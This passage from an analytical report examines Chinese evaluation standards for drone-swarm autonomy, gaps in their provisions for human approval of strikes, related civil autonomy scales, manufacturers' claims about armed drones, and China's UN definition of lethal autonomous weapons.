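| Group B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Group C | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Entropy (e) | 0.995 | 0.921 |
| 1 − e | 0.0048 | 0.0794 |

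The groups differ much more on intent than on threat assessment, so the entropy weight for intent is about 16.7 times as large. If the experts rank intent first, r is 16.7, the weights are 0.94 for intent and 0.06 for threat assessment, and Group C scores 0.32 for this capability. If the experts rank threat assessment first, their ranking contradicts the entropy weights, so r is 1, each indicator gets a weight of 0.5, and Group C scores 0.50.

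If the evaluation covered only this capability, the experts' change of mind would raise group C from the lowest grade to the middle one, although its drones had not changed. Even experts who feel strongly that threat assessment matters more than intent can only make the two count equally in this example.

An entropy weight measures how well an indicator distinguishes the groups, not how much it matters in combat. If every group recognised exactly half of its targets, target recognition would have an entropy weight of zero, even though all the groups were bad at it. If the experts also ranked that indicator below another in the same capability, the formula would require dividing by zero, and CICC provides no rule for this case.

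Converting the indicators to a common scale causes another difficulty. For sensing of the environment, CICC specifies "min-max" normalisation, which sets the bottom of a range to 0 and the top to 1, but it names no method for most other indicators. If evaluators used min-max throughout and took the range from the groups being compared, the best of three poor groups could score 1 and the worst of three excellent groups could score 0. Adding another group could also change the other groups' scores, as with Yan and Liu's weights for ground-attack drones. Fixed limits, such as 0 and 100 per cent, would avoid both problems.

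### The three grades

The total determines one of three grades:

| Grade | Score | What the group recognises | How it plans | How it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple intelligence (简单智能) | 0–0.35 | Actions in a simple environment | Divides up basic tasks | Keeps formation and avoids collisions within the group |
| Group collaboration (群体协作) | 0.35–0.75 | Static targets, and intentions in a simple environment | Plans small tasks, with limited replanning | Also avoids static obstacles and reorganises after losses |
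| Swarm intelligence (群体智能) | 0.75–1 | Moving targets, and intentions in a complex environment, in real time | Plans long-range tasks and replans well | Also avoids moving obstacles |

The top grade is for groups that can handle sudden, complex tasks against strong opposition and with limited resources. None of the three descriptions includes a human role in a strike.

A group's report includes both the label and the description of its grade. The report for a group that scores 0.80 will therefore describe it as able to recognise moving targets, whether or not it is. Because the score is an average, excellent navigation may have made up for poor recognition.

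### The indicators closest to targeting

Five of the awareness indicators bear directly on what a group of armed drones would attack.

| Indicator | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Target detection rate | Targets detected ÷ targets present |
| Target recognition rate | Targets correctly recognised ÷ targets present |
| Threat assessment confidence | Threat levels judged correctly ÷ all threat judgements |
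| Intent recognition accuracy | Enemy intentions recognised correctly ÷ all enemy intentions |
| Warning accuracy | Warnings that prove correct ÷ all warnings |

The recognition rate does not account for false alarms. Suppose the coast has 10 missile launchers and 990 lorries. The drones correctly recognise 9 of the launchers but also mistake 20 lorries for launchers. Their recognition rate is 0.90. CICC also gives a formula for accuracy, which comes to 0.979 because it counts the 970 lorries the drones correctly rejected. Both figures are high even though 20 of the 29 vehicles the drones would report as launchers are lorries.

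If the drones warned about each of the 29 vehicles, only 9 of the warnings would be right, and the warning accuracy indicator would reveal the problem. But it is one of 39 indicators, and it covers predictions of danger, so a parked lorry might never trigger a warning.

The testing standard also has a drafting error in the same place. In its instructions for recording results, CICC defines the number of targets correctly recognised as the number present, and the number present as the number of tasks completed. A tester who followed this literally would get a meaningless figure. A smaller error is in the evaluation standard's grade table, which misprints 0.35 as "035". Users could easily correct both, but the first is surprising in a document meant to make tests repeatable.

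Under the situational awareness standard, software assesses threats by collecting data such as each target's type, speed, distance and weapons, calculating a threat value, sorting the targets into levels and ranking them. CICC intends the ranking to give decision-makers an order for dealing with the targets, so a mistake in the assessment could move a harmless vehicle to the top of a list for attack.

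CICC says that industry standards usually set a minimum for the threat-assessment indicator, "such as ≥0.8", to decide whether a system can go into combat. The figure is only an example and isn't in the grade table, so a group could score below 0.8 on threat assessment and still reach the top grade. CICC gives the same example figure for warning accuracy, as a condition for use in complex confrontations.

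A group that only just met this minimum would get one threat judgement in five wrong. The indicator weights all errors equally, so rating a missile launcher as harmless counts the same as rating a school bus as a serious threat, although the first error endangers the drones' own side and the second endangers children.

Establishing which judgements were right is also hard. For physical tests, CICC allows testers to determine the true threat from later analysis, expert opinion or reliable intelligence. This is easy in an exercise, because the organisers know which vehicles are playing the enemy, but in a war the experts might make the same mistake as the software.

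Recognition of intent goes further, as the software infers from the enemy's movements, formation and behaviour whether they are attacking, defending, retreating or feinting. CICC regards this ability as a dividing line between levels of intelligence. The examples of intent don't include surrender, which would be the most important one for an armed drone to recognise, because soldiers who have surrendered are no longer lawful targets.

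### A strike with approval and a strike without it

None of the 39 indicators records whether a person approved a strike or could have vetoed or stopped it. CICC mentions "target attack" (目标攻击) as part of motion control, but the motion-control indicators measure how well the drones follow a path, hold their attitude and keep to a schedule.

Two groups of identical drones could each score 0.80 and get the grade "swarm intelligence". In one, the software sends every proposed target to an operator and waits for a reply. In the other, the drones fire as soon as the software assigns them a target. A buyer who saw only the grade and score couldn't tell which group was which.

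Approval could affect the score indirectly, through the indicator for timing:

timing score = 1 − (total deviation from planned times / total of planned times)

If a drone is scheduled to release its weapon 60 seconds into the attack and the operator answers 6 seconds late, the timing score for that action is 0.90. With a weight of 0.03, this would lower the overall score by only 0.003. Planners could avoid the loss by scheduling time for the operator's reply.

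A veto could lower the group's score more, because one decision-making indicator is the share of tasks that the group completes. If the drones receive 50 strike tasks and an operator calls off 5 because the targets turn out to be lorries, the completion rate could drop to 0.90. The operator's correct decisions would then count against the group in the same way as five missed targets. Evaluators could leave the cancelled strikes out of the total, but CICC gives no instruction to do so.

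One indicator measures how long the software takes to produce a prediction after it receives data, with 200 milliseconds as an example of a limit. An operator could then spend a minute considering the prediction without affecting the result, so the indicator wouldn't penalise a system for requiring operator approval.

### Authority in the companion standards

The standard can reasonably measure effectiveness without settling who has authority, provided that rules on authority exist elsewhere. The obvious place to look for them is the rest of the series, especially the parts on architecture and decision-making.

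In the architecture standard, CICC includes a command centre, which manages the whole mission and makes decisions, and a terminal where operators can watch the drones, give orders, receive warnings and intervene. An operator could presumably use the terminal to stop an attack, but the drones do not have to wait for the operator before starting one.

The standard also requires drones that lose their network connection to be able to carry out their preset tasks using their own sensors and stored knowledge. It makes no exception for weapons. A drone whose preset task is to destroy any launcher in a given valley may therefore attack when no operator can reach it, unless the user has made approval part of the task.

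#### The decision module

The architecture standard also outlines the decision-making module, which T/CICC 02004 covers. The software interprets a higher-level order, ranks the targets, divides the order into subtasks, groups the drones, and generates and improves several plans. It then assigns the tasks and replans if the situation changes. The outline begins with a human order but has no step at which someone approves the chosen plan or a particular target.

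The ranking step is easy to misread in English because 目标 can mean either "target" or "objective". In the terminology standard, CICC translates the step as "objective ranking" and defines it as putting task objectives in order by value, cost, risk and urgency, which could also describe civilian work such as deliveries. But in the architecture standard, CICC says the software selects and ranks "target objects" (目标对象) to get the greatest benefit from the action, which for armed drones comes close to choosing whom to attack.

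The terminology standard defines intelligent decision-making as a process in which the unmanned system "autonomously" generates a strategy for coordinated action. A commander might still have to approve that strategy, but none of the 78 terms CICC defines refers to approval, a veto or human takeover.

T/CICC 02004 could add an approval step to the outline, but none of the evaluation standard's ten decision-making indicators would show whether a group followed that step.

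#### Confirming the picture

The situational awareness standard gives people the most specific role before an attack. Commanders decide what information the system should collect, point out valuable targets it may have missed, add their own knowledge, and give final confirmation (最终确认) of the core information about the situation. CICC says the purpose is to make the system's output credible and usable.

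This could prevent some mistaken strikes, because a commander might notice that a supposed launcher is a lorry. But a commander could confirm that a vehicle is a launcher and still not want to strike it because it is parked beside a hospital. CICC also doesn't specify whether "core" information includes the identity of every target or only a general picture of the battlefield. In a fight with hundreds of moving vehicles, a commander could confirm the general picture more quickly than the identity of every target.

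#### Taking over

CICC's planning standard contains the firmest requirement for human control. The system must keep a channel through which a person can take over, remotely or on site. When someone takes over, the system must pause automatic replanning, show the current situation and confirm the transfer of control.

This is an emergency power to interrupt rather than to approve. CICC gives lost communications and faulty algorithms as examples of emergencies, but remote takeover normally needs a working link, and nobody can take over on the spot when a drone is over enemy territory. It is also unclear whether pausing replanning would cancel a strike already in the plan, since a drone with a fixed route and release time might not need to replan.

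The planning standard mainly covers movement, which supports the defender's reply. Its example goals are places to assemble, observe or pass through, and it lists weapons only as one kind of payload, alongside cameras and radars. A company that sprays crops with 20 drones needs rules to prevent collisions but has no use for rules on approving strikes.

However, under the same standard, planners estimate a target's value by its importance, how soon it might escape and its influence within the opponent's network. Those criteria suit a military task such as attacking a command post much better than a civilian one such as crop spraying. The motion control standard gives "目标投放" (releasing something at a target) as an example of an action that drones must time precisely. CICC doesn't specify whether the drones would release a bomb or a parcel, and mentions no human role in the release.

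The planning standard has rules for some situations in which a drone must not simply carry on. For example, if the software can't find an acceptable new route in time, the affected drones automatically stop, return or destroy themselves, depending on the fault. The standard has no similar rule for a missing approval, such as one requiring drones to hold fire if nobody has agreed to the strike.

Together, the companion standards let the user decide whether a person must approve each strike. A commander could approve every strike, or launch a swarm with a list of target types and wait for it to return, and comply with the standards either way. The series is therefore not evidence that China intends its drones to kill without approval, nor does the takeover requirement show that a person will decide on each strike.

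CICC's testing standard has no test for the takeover channel, so the channel might not work when someone needs it. The standard sets out tests in simulation, with real hardware connected to a simulation, and outdoors, with groups of 2 to more than 20 drones. Testers delay messages by up to two seconds, jam signals, block satellite navigation and disable individual drones. The targets include vehicles, ships and people. Testers record how quickly the drones replan and how the network recovers, but not whether an operator can take control or how long that takes.

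## Civil standards and manufacturers' claims

*A Review of Research on Classification Standards for UAV Autonomous Control* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Chinese and foreign standards for grading drone autonomy and found that they were based on inconsistent methods and perspectives. Two of its four authors work at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, an institute that writes aviation standards, and the other two work at the Beijing Institute of Technology.

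"Level 3" means different things on different scales. On the American ACL scale, a level 3 drone adapts to faults and rough air. On Yan and Liu's scale for ground-attack drones, a grade III drone replans its route in real time. The command-and-control society's scale has only three grades, so its third is the highest a group of drones can reach.

Hu and colleagues recommend, for commercial reasons, that the industry agree on one grading method and make it a standard. China is promoting a "low-altitude economy" of delivery drones, air taxis and similar services, and new product requirements and regulations for it keep appearing. If a city allowed only level 4 drones to fly over houses, manufacturers would need to know which scale the rule used. A scale written for that purpose would not need to cover permission to fire weapons.

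### Flight tests for large civil drones

The names of two of the reviewers, Shu Zhenjie and Hu Yingdong, also appear among the drafters of GB/T 44166-2024, a national standard for testing civil drones. The standard, *Flight test requirements for autonomous capability* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), covers large and medium-sized fixed-wing drones. It took effect on 1 January 2025, and the "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory.

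The standard sets out tests and a test report but does not define a scale of levels. Testers examine how the drone flies, how it recognises and responds to risks to flight safety, and whether a person can intervene. They test the risk responses on the ground first and begin flight tests only once the ground results are satisfactory.

The drafters define "autonomous capability" to include two modes. In autonomous mode, the drone makes the decisions without operator intervention. In automatic mode, the drone follows a preset program, and a person makes the important decisions and sends instructions. A drone can therefore have autonomous capability under this definition even if a person makes all its important decisions.

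These definitions refer only to flying. If someone applied them to an armed drone, firing would surely count as an important decision, so it would require a human instruction in automatic mode but not in autonomous mode.

The test of human intervention fills a gap in the command-and-control society's testing standard, which has no test of the takeover channel. It is probably easier than a takeover in war, though, because the weather, runway and electromagnetic environment must all be within the drone's technical requirements. A successful takeover therefore shows that the link works in the conditions its designers planned for, but an enemy with a powerful jammer would try to push the electromagnetic environment outside those conditions.

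### An international scale for flight control

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a six-level scale, ISO 25132, *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* (2026). It runs from no autonomy at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5, and the levels depend on how a human and a machine divide the work.

China leads the working group drafting the standard, according to SJAC's *ISO/TC20/SC16「無人航空機システム」第19回国際会議報告* (2025), a Japanese aerospace association's report on a June 2025 meeting. That gives Chinese engineers some influence over the text, but it doesn't show that China proposed the standard or that the PLA has any interest in it.

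In July 2025 the project's title was still "Classification of civil unmanned aircraft system (UAS) autonomous flight control levels". The newer title replaces "autonomous" with "automation" and limits the subject to flight control subsystems. This is a useful correction, because readers could easily have thought an "autonomous level" described the whole aircraft. The draft released for comment in May 2026 also describes human and machine roles separately for different flight functions (ISO, 2026), which is closer to the cobweb model than to a single scale.

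A drone could take off, avoid other aircraft and land at level 5 and still need its operator to approve every shot, because firing a weapon isn't a flight function.

### Cars and military vehicles

China's national standard for driving automation, GB/T 40429-2021, also has six levels. Like the drone test standard, it is a recommended one.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who deals with a failure |
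|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emergency assistance | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Partial driver assistance | Driver and system together | Driver |
| 2 | Combined driver assistance | System, while the driver supervises | Driver |
| 3 | Conditionally automated driving | System | A person who takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Highly automated driving | System | System |
| 5 | Fully automated driving | System | System |

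At level 3, the system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, such as a motorway in good weather. The person can stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over. At level 4, the person can ignore the request, because the car can stop safely on its own. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

This works because a car can usually do something safe when nobody answers. A weapon can too, by holding its fire, but only if its designers make that the default. That choice separates steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale, but it would not change an armed vehicle's driving automation level.

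A vehicle with a higher driving level can be less dangerous than one with a lower level. A level 5 armoured vehicle might drive itself to a hilltop but fire only with permission. A soldier might drive a level 0 vehicle to the same hilltop and leave it there with a turret that fires at anything moving.

"Takeover" can also change meaning within a single civil scheme. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Taxonomy of Autonomation Level for Autonomous Road Transportation Systems* (2025), a draft voluntary standard from August 2025, uses the driving levels to help grade whole road networks. A network's grade depends on its roadside equipment, its traffic control centre and the share of moving cars using level 3 automation or higher.

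In a partly autonomous network, the driver must take over when the car issues a takeover request. In a highly autonomous one, the driver may ignore the request, and the system then takes over. In a fully autonomous one, the system can take over every connected car. Takeover at that point means that the system takes control from a person, whereas in the command-and-control society's planning standard it means that a person interrupts the machine. The traffic control centre can drive cars remotely in an emergency, so even at the highest grade a person outside the car may still have considerable power over it.

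Reports on Chinese military vehicles tend to describe autonomy more loosely than these levels do. The trade site Army Technology describes a family of unmanned Lynx all-terrain vehicles, some armed and some carrying supplies, that the PLA showed in October 2021, but gives no driving level for them. It judges from videos that many Chinese unmanned vehicles are simply remote-controlled.

It also describes a convoy system in which one or two soldiers drive the first lorry and the others follow it without drivers. Reports of the system date from 2017, and the PLA had not put it into service when Army Technology wrote. The system would be hard to place on the civil scale because the following lorries steer themselves but a person chooses the route.

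### Ships and armed boats

The China Classification Society, which surveys and certifies ships, has separate grades for remote control (R) and autonomous operation (A) in its rules for intelligent ships. At R1, people on shore can run the ship while a crew is aboard to take over. At R2 there is no crew, so only the people on shore can step in.

The human fallback at R2 depends entirely on the communication link. This is a reasonable risk for a cargo ship, which can slow down or hold its position if the link fails, but a much bigger problem for submersibles. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) explains that underwater vessels can receive only low-bandwidth, long-wavelength radio signals, which makes close human control over long distances very difficult. An armed submersible may therefore need permission to attack before it dives.

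China's best-known armed robot boat is JARI, which a subsidiary of the state shipbuilder displayed in September 2018. Kania says its makers reportedly designed it for both the PLA Navy and export. A foreign buyer could use a navigation grade to judge whether JARI can cross a busy strait without a collision, but not whether a person or the boat's software fires its weapons.

The Zhu Hai Yun is harder to grade on any scale that gives one grade per ship. Officially it is an ocean research vessel, but Army Technology reports that its makers expected to deliver it to the navy. Its AI system reportedly lets it launch, recover and coordinate up to 50 unmanned aircraft, boats and submersibles. A grade for the mother ship wouldn't cover what those craft may do after launch, and they could all be under different orders.

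### What Ziyan advertised

Weapons companies have more reason than standards bodies to describe what their machines do in combat, and to exaggerate it. The Chinese product that has drawn the most attention is Blowfish, a family of small electric helicopter drones from Ziyan, the Zhuhai firm that helped draft the command-and-control society's evaluation standard.

At a 2018 arms exhibition, Ziyan showed the Blowfish I with three small bombs under its body. The autonomy Army Recognition described concerned flight; an operator could fly the aircraft by hand or put it in autonomous mode, and it could take off and land by itself in bad weather.

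The claims became bolder the next year. Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019) reported Ziyan's statement that up to ten of its drones could form a swarm at the push of a button, avoid each other and find their way to a designated target. Some would carry mortar shells, others grenade launchers, and others would crash into the target. Once ordered to attack, the drones would engage the target autonomously and then fly home.

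So in Ziyan's own description, the drones receive an order before they attack. Li Jiafu would probably class this as "human on the loop", because the drones follow instructions and a person has to act before they strike. The American classification depends on what the order contains. If the operator has picked out a particular lorry, the swarm is semi-autonomous, however the drones divide up the work. If the order is to attack whatever they find in a village, the drones choose the targets themselves.

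Ziyan's marketing for the Blowfish A3, a drone that carries a machine gun, did not mention an order to attack. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) quotes the company as saying that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", with "fixed-point timing detection, fixed-range reconnaissance, and targeted precision strikes" as examples.

This is the strongest evidence that Ziyan was advertising a drone that kills by itself, and it is rather ambiguous. The first two examples read like stiff translations of ordinary preset tasks, such as flying to a set place at a set time and looking around. If the third is also a preset task, a "targeted precision strike" could mean flying to coordinates that an operator has entered, but it could also mean that the drone finds a person and shoots. A foreign customer might well have hoped for the second meaning, and Ziyan had little commercial reason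 to rule it out.

### What American officials said

In November 2019 the U.S. defence secretary, Mark Esper, made claims like these an international issue. According to the official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal targeted strikes. Esper named no company. Kania thinks he may have meant Ziyan, and Defense One used the Blowfish A3 as its example.

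Esper's claim was narrower than some reports of it. He said that the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East and, in a separate sentence beginning "in addition", that manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous. Defense One described the exports in two ways that the transcript doesn't support. Its opening sentence combined Esper's statements, so that China was exporting drones with advertised lethal autonomy to the Middle East. Its next sentence dropped "advertised" and described drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight".

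Breaking Defense noted that Esper clearly stressed the word "advertised" and took this as a sign of some doubt about the manufacturers' claims. In a later speech published by the U.S. Department of War, Esper again qualified the claims, referring to autonomous drones that manufacturers "claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes".

A poorly engineered Chinese drone might still be able to kill without human approval, and it would be more dangerous to bystanders than a good one. Breaking Defense points out that an indiscriminate weapon is much easier to build than one that distinguishes between targets. Software that detects something the size and temperature of a human body is far simpler than software that can tell a civilian from a soldier. A drone that attacks without approval also doesn't need a secure link that resists jamming.

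### The evidence for a Blowfish that fires by itself

Some of the necessary parts seem to exist. Army Recognition reports that the A3's aiming system can detect, identify and track a moving target and calculate its speed and path. The drones in a swarm communicate with each other, so they can keep formation and avoid collisions even without a signal from the ground. Their control link reaches 30 kilometres, which a drone cruising at 60 kilometres an hour would cover in half an hour.

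None of these features determines who fires. In the same 2019 appearance, Esper described a future American tank whose AI scans the horizon, tells civilian trucks from enemy vehicles within milliseconds and could turn the gun towards the threat. "The man in the loop" then decides whether to pull the trigger. Before that decision, the tank would do much the same job as the A3's aiming system.

It would be more informative to know whether the drones keep shooting when the link fails. Flying in formation without a signal is a safety feature if they stop, but if they keep shooting, it would let a swarm attack with nobody able to call it off.

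Sales are also weak evidence of autonomy. Defense One, citing a February 2019 paper by the Pentagon official Greg Allen, reported that Ziyan was negotiating to sell the Blowfish A2 to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The A2 carries mortar shells or a grenade launcher. Dominguez, citing Chinese state media, reported in *PLAGF's Tibet Military District orders new VTOL UAVs, says report* that the district ordered an undisclosed number of A2s during border tensions with India. The order included a second drone, and Ziyan listed transport, reconnaissance and "tactical strike" among the uses of the two. Part of the PLA therefore probably wanted armed Blowfish drones, but an army could buy them for remote-controlled attacks.

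Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021), a campaign group's report, includes Blowfish and JARI among ten examples meant to inform thinking about the trend. That is a fair use of them, but the public evidence, which is mainly advertising and lists of features, does not prove that Blowfish selects and kills people without approval. Kania wrote in April 2020 that there was no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon", one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

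Ziyan has since promoted a less warlike version, the Blowfish A4, which *Ziyan Unveils Next-Gen Multi-Purpose Unmanned Helicopter* (Macey, 2024) presents as a drone for jobs such as long-range mapping and cargo delivery. A civil flight-control standard would give an A4 carrying a parcel and an A3 carrying a machine gun the same level if they flew equally well autonomously.

### Other manufacturers

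Some Chinese industry claims are forecasts, and at least one has not come true. In 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state arms maker NORINCO, predicted that battlefields would have "no people fighting" as early as 2025.

Kania quotes a missile designer at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation as expecting future cruise missiles to have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". Commanders would be able to control the missiles in real time, fire and forget them, or give them extra tasks in flight, so human control over the same missile could range from close control to none after launch, depending on the mission.

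More recent publicity has emphasised the number of drones. EurAsian Times (2026) describes Atlas, a Chinese swarm system. Its launch vehicle first appeared at a 2024 air show and carried the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group in state media footage. Each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can control 96, the full load of two launch vehicles. Like the figure of more than 200 drones controlled by one soldier, this number doesn't show whether anyone approves each strike.

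## China's definition of an autonomous weapon at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats have submitted an official description of an autonomous weapon to meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. Engineers' scales and manufacturers' brochures, by contrast, don't commit the Chinese government to anything. The parties to the CCW have discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" since 2014, but there is still no commonly agreed definition, according to the UN disarmament office's *What are LAWS?*. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

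### The five characteristics

China listed five characteristics in an April 2018 position paper and repeated them, with small changes, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The table gives the 2022 wording and, for each characteristic, a weapon or drone that lacks it.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the 2022 paper | What lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | An unarmed reconnaissance drone |
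| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | A drone whose operator approves each shot |
| Impossibility for termination | Once the operation starts, "there is no way to terminate" it | A swarm that a commander can recall |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | A drone that attacks only radars |
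| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | A land mine |

The list's purpose changed more between the two papers than its contents did. In 2018 the list described lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, which reproduces part of a 2023 journal article, calls the five items on that list "essential features", so a weapon that lacked any one of them would not have counted as a lethal autonomous weapon.

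In 2022 China applied the list only to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. It added a class of "acceptable" weapons, which it said states should regulate. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with international humanitarian law.

In the 2022 paper, China proposes a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics", which suggests that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. But the paper introduces the list with the words "should include but not limited to". This could mean that an unacceptable weapon needs the five and perhaps others too, or that a different trait could also make a weapon unacceptable. China does not state that a weapon with only four of the five is acceptable.

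Some weapons fall between the two classes, and the paper has no rule for them. An example would be a drone that hunts radars, never learns, and accepts no commands after launch. The proposed ban doesn't cover it because it isn't indiscriminate and doesn't evolve, but it doesn't qualify as acceptable either because nobody can suspend it.

### A line and a ladder

The engineers' scales rank systems by how much they do by themselves, and no level on these scales makes a weapon illegal. China's definition instead separates weapons that would be banned from those that would be permitted. It doesn't distinguish a remote-controlled drone from a swarm that picks its own targets, as long as both are permitted.

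China's 2022 paper recommends "tiered and categorized regulation" for acceptable weapons and encourages more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution. A technical scale of autonomy levels could help supply those criteria, although the paper cites no such scale. The paper also gives a good reason not to assign a single grade to the whole machine. A reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns, because its autonomy plays no part in killing.

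The next table compares the top grade of each Chinese military or dual-use scheme with the five characteristics. "Required" means that a system must have the characteristic to earn the grade, "open" means that the grade doesn't determine whether the system has it, and "unlikely" means that the scheme suggests the system lacks it.

| Top grade | Lethality | Autonomy | No termination | Indiscriminate | Evolution |
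|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' drone scale, level 9 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Wang and Liu's cobweb, attack 9 | Required | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Li Jiafu, human outside the loop | Open | Probably required | Open | Unlikely | Open |
| Hua Ji, machine-autonomous | Open | Probably required | Open | Open | Open |
| Yan and Liu, grade V | Required | Unlikely | Open | Unlikely | Partly required |
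| Command-and-control society, swarm intelligence | Open | Open | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open |

A few of these entries are judgement calls. Yan and Liu leave the final decision to humans even at grade V, which conflicts with China's idea of autonomy unless that decision comes before the task begins. They also grade learning, which isn't the same as exceeding human expectations. The command-and-control society's planning standard requires a channel for human takeover, but the grade itself doesn't. The table leaves out the civil scales, which don't cover weapons.

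No top grade requires all five characteristics. Higher grades call for systems that recognise more targets and read the enemy's intentions more accurately, and a weapon that kills indiscriminately needs neither ability. A crude land mine comes closer to China's definition than an advanced swarm does. It has every characteristic except evolution, since it is lethal, needs no human involvement once armed, usually can't be called off, and kills whoever steps on it.

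### A fully autonomous swarm with a recall button

Suppose 50 drones with the command-and-control society's top grade set out to destroy missile launchers along a coast. They find the launchers, divide them up and fire without anyone approving the strikes. Because the commander has a working recall button and can terminate the operation, the swarm falls outside China's proposed ban, even if the commander never looks at the screen.

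This would also be true of a swarm with the highest grade on any other scale, because adding a recall button needn't reduce what the swarm can do. On Sheridan's scale, the swarm could be at step 7.

The swarm is harder to classify if the enemy jams the link. The commander can no longer stop the drones, but "no way to terminate" could refer only to weapons built without any means of stopping them. China's condition for acceptable weapons is stricter. If people must be able to suspend a weapon "at any time", a swarm that keeps attacking while jammed doesn't meet that condition.

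Designers could also avoid the other characteristics fairly easily. The test for autonomy covers "the entire process" of a task, so one human intervention might be enough for a weapon to fail it. China doesn't specify whether the task is, for example, a whole patrol or a single strike. If it is a ten-hour patrol, a course correction long before the attack could count as the intervention, but it wouldn't count if the task is only the strike.

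Engineers could prevent evolution by freezing the software before launch. A drone might have learned to recognise tanks from a million pictures, but if nothing it encounters in the field can change its software, it doesn't learn through interaction with its environment. The boundary is less clear for a drone whose planning software records information during a mission and acts on it later, because its behaviour changes without retraining.

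### Is the definition too narrow?

Critics have objected to the definition since it appeared. In April 2018 Kania wrote in Lawfare that China characterised autonomous weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions". The Lieber Institute argues that the 2022 version's cumulative test also excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. Some of these could still fail to tell civilians from soldiers reliably or to take proper precautions in a crowded area.

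Indiscriminate killing is the clearest example of the problem. A drone that mistakes one lorry in five for a missile launcher is dangerously inaccurate, but it escapes the ban because it doesn't kill "regardless of" its targets. A ban limited to weapons that do would add little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

China's original proposal would also have banned only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the Chinese delegation called for the ban on 13 April 2018 but stressed that it was "limited to use only". The same day, China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible, since the ban would let armed forces keep developing the weapons,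 and a swarm in a contest need not be lethal.

In 2022 China proposed following the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which bans their use and transfer but does not explicitly ban developing or producing them. The protocol is also a precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it widely. That precedent is probably the best defence of China's definition, which fits few existing weapons but may be meant to stop a future machine that nobody can control.

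China also argues against a broad ban on the grounds that autonomy in some steps of an attack doesn't necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence or restrict peaceful technology. It warns that widening the discussion would make agreement harder. Weapons outside a narrower ban would still be subject to regulation, humanitarian law and measures such as training for their users. But countries would choose the measures "based on their own national situation", so the regulation might be quite weak.

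These are reasonable arguments against banning all autonomy, but they don't justify limiting a ban to weapons with all five characteristics. States could prohibit lethal weapons that act without human control and nobody can stop, whether or not the weapons learn or kill indiscriminately. That would still allow reconnaissance drones, and ship's guns that an operator can shut off.

Finland, France, Germany and four other European countries proposed a broader ban, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. It would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", whether or not they evolve or kill indiscriminately. It too would probably permit the swarm with the recall button, although the swarm would have to meet the countries' proposed rules on human control.

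### China's position in 2025 and 2026

China still supports a treaty in principle. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered in October, China backed negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". States would first have to agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted the next month, China asked for substantive progress "as soon as possible" but did not repeat the five characteristics. The Lieber Institute reports that China kept the cumulative test through the expert group's 2025 sessions, and that in November 2025 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution urging faster work, which 156 states backed and the United States and Russia voted against.

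Meanwhile, the CCW's expert group was drafting a much broader description. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The weapon doesn't have to be impossible to stop, indiscriminate or able to evolve. This description only sets the scope of the discussion and doesn't prohibit every weapon it covers. It should therefore be compared with China's 2018 list, which also described the whole category, rather than with the ban China proposed in 2022.

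China tried to narrow the text at the group's final session. On 31 August, the Chinese delegate warned that too narrow a scope would leave loopholes and too wide a scope would hinder future technology (United Nations, 2026). The delegate wanted to exclude long-existing weapons that international law already regulated, and supported the text's general structure but asked for two changes.

One Chinese proposal was to delete a sentence that counts a weapon as autonomous when a human has only set its list of potential targets. China feared that the sentence might cover missiles. Another sentence already excluded weapons whose users choose the specific target, such as a missile aimed at one ship. The deletion would have mattered more for a missile or drone that searches an area for any ship of a given type, because a state could then have argued that writing the list was enough human intervention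 for the weapon not to count as autonomous.

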